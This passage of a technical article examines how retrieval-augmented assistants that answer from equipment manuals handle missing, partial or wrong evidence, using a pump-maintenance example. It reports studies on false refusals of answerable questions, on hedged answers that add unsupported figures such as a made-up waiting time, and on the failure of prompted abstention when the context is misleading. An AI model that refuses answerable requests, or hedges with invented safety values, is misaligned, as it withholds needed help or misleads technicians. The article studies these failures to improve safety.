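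A better model can sometimes decline more unanswerable questions without refusing many more answerable ones. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared two models in a system that answers from World Bank documents. GPT-5 declined 72.2% of on-topic but unanswerable questions, while Apertus, an open Swiss model, declined 22.6%. On separate sets of answerable questions, both models refused less than 5%.

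Both models declined unrelated trivia questions more often, GPT-5 86.5% of the time and Apertus 35.0%. A missing answer is evidently harder to detect when the retrieved text is on the right subject. When asked about a Nigerian livestock project that wasn't in the documents, Apertus described a different Nigerian project and cited a real file. A technician could similarly be given the procedure for a different pump, with a real page number.

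### Partly supported answers

Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, counted hedges separately from clear refusals and confident answers. They defined a hedge as a response that admits information is missing and then supplies something related. Their test used Korean policy reports, with 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. They compared plain RAG with a five-stage system that plans, searches, drafts and checks. One variant of that system also had improved ranking and a guard that could replace an answer with a refusal if the answer failed the final check.

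| System, first run | Unanswerable: refused / hedged / answered | Answerable: refused / hedged / answered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 10 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 72 |
| Five-stage system | 0 / 9 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 89 |
| Five-stage system with guard and improved ranking | 8 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 5 / 78 |

Ten unanswerable questions are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the hedges are worrying. A hedge about the pump might be "The manual gives no waiting time, but pumps of this type usually need 5 minutes." A technician in a hurry could easily act on the 5-minute figure.

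In about half of the false refusals, plain RAG had retrieved at least one passage that annotators had marked as evidence, but it had retrieved all the marked passages in only one case per run. Khoeurn and colleagues count these refusals as errors because the reports contained the answers. But when the user is about to open a pump, refusing to answer from partial evidence may be the right decision.

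Safety content is hardest to handle when search retrieves only part of the evidence. If search finds the filter procedure but misses section 2.4, a full refusal withholds the correct torque values and may lead the technician to work from memory. An answer based on the retrieved text omits all four safety instructions.

A sufficiency check may not detect the problem. Chen and colleagues developed a small scorer, RINSE, that judges the evidence before the model answers. It ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly and 50% by chance. One of its three signals measures whether the text covers every part of the question. But "How do I change the filter?" doesn't mention pressure, so the filter chunk would probably pass.

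The requirement therefore has to come from somewhere other than the question, such as the filter chunk's metadata record. If that record lists section 2.4 under "Required first", software can detect that the section is missing, hold back the steps and give a specific reason. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system whose refusals distinguish an absent topic from one that is present but lacks the necessary information. For the pump, a useful message would be: "I found the filter procedure but not section 2.4, which explains how to make the pump safe. Read that section before opening the pump."

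Refusal also offers little protection when the retrieved text is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests small models on passages in which a plausible wrong answer has replaced the right one. The models were prompted to decline in such cases, but the prompting failed. Outdated documentation can cause the same problem, because a superseded 5-minute wait is just as plausible as the current 10-minute one.

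### Repairing flagged answers

Instead of refusing, a system can try to correct the answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares three ways of doing this on the 916 RAGTruth responses that its detector flagged. A program split them into 7,926 claims, and a verifier model estimated how likely it was that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims below 50% went to repair:

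- Deletion removed all of them.
- Replacement substituted the closest source text, or deleted the claim if that text failed a check.
- Rewriting had a small model reword the claim. If the new wording failed the check, the system tried replacement and then deletion.

The check rejected new text with numbers, dates or names that were not in the source, and ran the verifier again. Three other models or prompts then judged the repaired answers. The last three columns give the share of answers that each judge still considered to have unsupported content.

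| Repair | Claims kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replacement | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion left the fewest answers with unsupported content, but it kept only 64.3% of the text, compared with 80.1% for rewriting. The ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages of answers with unsupported content, because the judges also flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean.

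The verifier flagged too many claims. Among the claims that the researchers could match to human annotations, it flagged 2,584, but people had marked unsupported text in only 1,035 of them. It flagged 27% of the sound claims. If it flagged correct safety instructions at the same rate, and independently of one another, the chance that four would all survive deletion is 0.73⁴, or about 28%. Instructions that stay close to the manual's wording would probably be flagged less often. Still, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers, and deletion removed an average of 2.69 claims from each edited answer.

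In one example from the study, the model wrote the instruction "Scroll down to the Default browser section", but the name in the source is "Web browser section". Rewriting the instruction corrected the name and kept the step, which deletion removed.

The same thing could happen to answer B from the pump example, which covers all six points but gives the wait as 2 minutes. Deleting the wait raises faithfulness from 83% to 100%. Completeness stays at 83% because the wrong wait earned no credit. But a user who would have waited 2 minutes now doesn't wait at all. If the verifier also wrongly deletes the V3 instruction, faithfulness remains at 100% while completeness falls to 67%.

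The study didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete or useful. For manuals, it seems safest never to delete a hazard instruction silently. The system should replace it with the manual's own text or withhold the answer.

### Looking for gaps and searching again

A system can check a draft for gaps and search for missing parts, such as a warning, that deleting claims can't restore. Chong (2026), in *Three Sides of Retrieval*, tested this with a factorial design, switching features on and off in every combination. The system answered questions about eight policy documents, procurement manuals and guides of 5 to 195 pages. One feature, a completeness check, looked for gaps in the answer and triggered another search. Another compared the question with the documents' headings and loaded whole pages from the matching sections. A third added chunks under the same heading but had no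 significant effect.

An LLM judge scored answers to 24 questions from two models on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Features | Completeness | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.50 | 3.65 | 66 s |
| Heading search | 3.90 | 3.83 | 73 s |
| Completeness check | 3.96 | 3.83 | 165 s |
| Both | 4.10 | 4.00 | 171 s |

The completeness check improved completeness by 0.46 points but more than doubled the response time. Heading search achieved most of that gain in a few extra seconds. A second search works best when it can reach different text, but the check searched the same chunks again. In another experiment, the completeness score was 4.19 when the check was combined with heading search, but only 3.90 when it was combined with a feature that split the question into smaller searches.

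These scores may overlook some omissions. Chong generated the reference answers with all the system's features on, then checked their facts by hand. A fact that the full system missed could therefore be missing from the reference too. Many of the questions also named what the answer should cover, such as "all disciplinary measures" and the due process required. The filter question doesn't mention precautions, so a completeness check for manuals would need an explicit instruction to look for anything that must be done before the first step.

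Searching again can also make refusal less reliable. In the *Minecraft* study by Thakur and colleagues, models acknowledged an average of 56.4% of missing answers, but only 46.4% with further searching. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. A system therefore needs to repeat its sufficiency check after each new search.

### Attaching warnings by rule

Software can add warnings without relying on the model to select them. When the system uses a procedure, it looks up the warnings linked to that procedure and copies them from the manual into the answer. This rule shows the warnings to the user, whereas reserved retrieval slots only add safety passages to the model's input.

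Some technical publications already have suitable links. S1000D, an international specification for technical publications, divides a manual into data modules, which S-Series' *About S1000D* defines as standalone units of information. According to Docuneering's *S1000D Complexity in a nutshell* (2025), a writer can put a warning directly in the text or refer to one stored elsewhere, including in a shared repository. The specification requires the warning to come first in its step or paragraph.

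For the pump, the filter procedure could have these links, shown here in simplified form:

| Identifier | Text to print | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Isolate the pump | None |
| W2 | Lock out the supply | None |
| W3 | Wait 10 minutes | None |
| W4 | Bleed valve V3 to 0 bar | Unit has an accumulator |

Let L(p) be the items linked to procedure p, and let u be what the system knows about the user's machine. The rule is:

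attached(p, u) = {x in L(p) : u does not rule out the condition of x}

The system would apply it as follows:

1. Search finds the filter procedure, and the system records its identifier.
2. Software retrieves W1 to W4 through the links.
3. It removes W4 only if it knows that the pump has no accumulator. Otherwise it prints W4 with its condition.
4. It places the instructions before the step for loosening the bolts. If it can't retrieve one of them, it withholds the procedure.

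Answer A contains only three of the six required facts: isolation, lockout and the 45 N·m torque. Attaching the four instructions raises that to five. The 28 N·m torque for aluminium housings is still missing because no link covers it. With answer B, the user would see both the manual's 10-minute wait and the model's 2-minute one. The model should therefore leave the safety steps to the software, or the software should check the model's text for conflicts.

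Attaching only text marked as a warning may not be enough. *MIL-DTL-23618H(AS)*, a US naval aviation specification, states that warnings must not contain procedural steps or direct maintenance actions. In a pump manual written to that rule, the warning might describe the danger of pressurised fluid, while the instruction to bleed V3 would appear elsewhere as an ordinary step. L(p) therefore has to include such preparatory steps as well as the warnings.

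Importing the files can also break the links between procedures and their warnings. *How to use the specification*, a chapter of S1000D, distinguishes self-contained data modules from those that need a common repository for content such as warnings and cautions. If a company loads modules that need the repository into a RAG system without it, a procedure may contain an identifier where the warning should be.

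Nobody seems to have tested attaching warnings by rule in a RAG system. The nearest tested example is still Ha and Islam's small trial with linked tools. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (2026) describes a related design for equipment on industrial networks. Its rules reject settings that violate safety limits, whatever the model writes, but they can accept a wrong value within the permitted range. A rule that allowed only 28 to 45 N·m would stop an instruction to tighten the pump's bolts to 900 N·m, but it would accept 45 N·m for an aluminium housing, where that torque is wrong.

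Attaching warnings by rule seems worth trying despite the lack of tests, because a warning no longer depends on the search finding section 2.4 or on the model including it in the answer. The system still has to find the right procedure, and someone has to maintain the links.

### The cost of too many warnings

A rule that attaches linked instructions should act only on the procedure in the answer, not on every procedure that search returns. If search returns five procedures, each with four linked instructions, attaching everything would give the user 20 instructions, though only four might apply. One of the others could be the 3-minute wait for a different pump.

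People may also skip warnings that do apply, which is one reason manual writers moved away from long warning blocks. *Way back When* (2016), a practitioner's blog post about S1000D, describes how easily a reference can put a warning in front of the user, then adds that whether users read it is "another matter". This is one person's impression, but it points out why checking that the warning appears on the screen is a weak test of this control.

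*MIL-DTL-23618H(AS)* requires warnings to be concise and to emphasise important and critical instructions. For an assistant, this is a reason not to put the whole safety chapter above every answer. Software can remove duplicate identifiers and any instruction whose condition the user's machine doesn't meet. Asking whether the pump has an accumulator could allow the system to omit the V3 instruction, but it should keep the instruction if the user doesn't know.

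Placement can also reduce clutter. General safety instructions can go before the first step, and a warning about one action can go directly before that action. A long list of warnings at the top resembles the manual's safety chapter, and the user may scroll past it to reach the steps.

### Whether users check the source

Users can catch remaining errors by following links to the manual, but only if they open the links and notice where the answer differs from the page. Kasneci and Kasneci cite studies in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and in which explanations didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the system. They also argue that reliance can grow with each satisfactory answer, while serious errors may be too rare to correct it. These studies concern reliance in general, so they don't show how often technicians open linked manual pages.

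Checking also takes time. Ha and colleagues built their Cessna system to reduce the burden of searching the manual, and much of that benefit disappears if technicians have to search again to verify each answer. In *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues (2026) studied RAG with the troubleshooting procedures of Fincantieri, which builds complex naval systems. They concluded that RAG can help operators react promptly, but that its recommendations need cross-validation before anyone acts on them.

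Even a careful reader can miss an omission. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients missed most of the planted omissions, although their task was to find errors. A link to the filter procedure may help a technician find a wrong torque, but the technician will reach section 2.4 only by following the reference to it.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing the exact supporting passages and separating evidence from the model's inferences. For the pump, the screen could show section 2.4 beside the filter steps, so the technician doesn't have to open anything. They also recommend steps that make people think before high-impact actions. The system could ask for the pressure reading at V3 before showing the instruction to loosen the bolts. This would draw the technician's attention to the valve, though someone in a hurry could still type 0 without looking.
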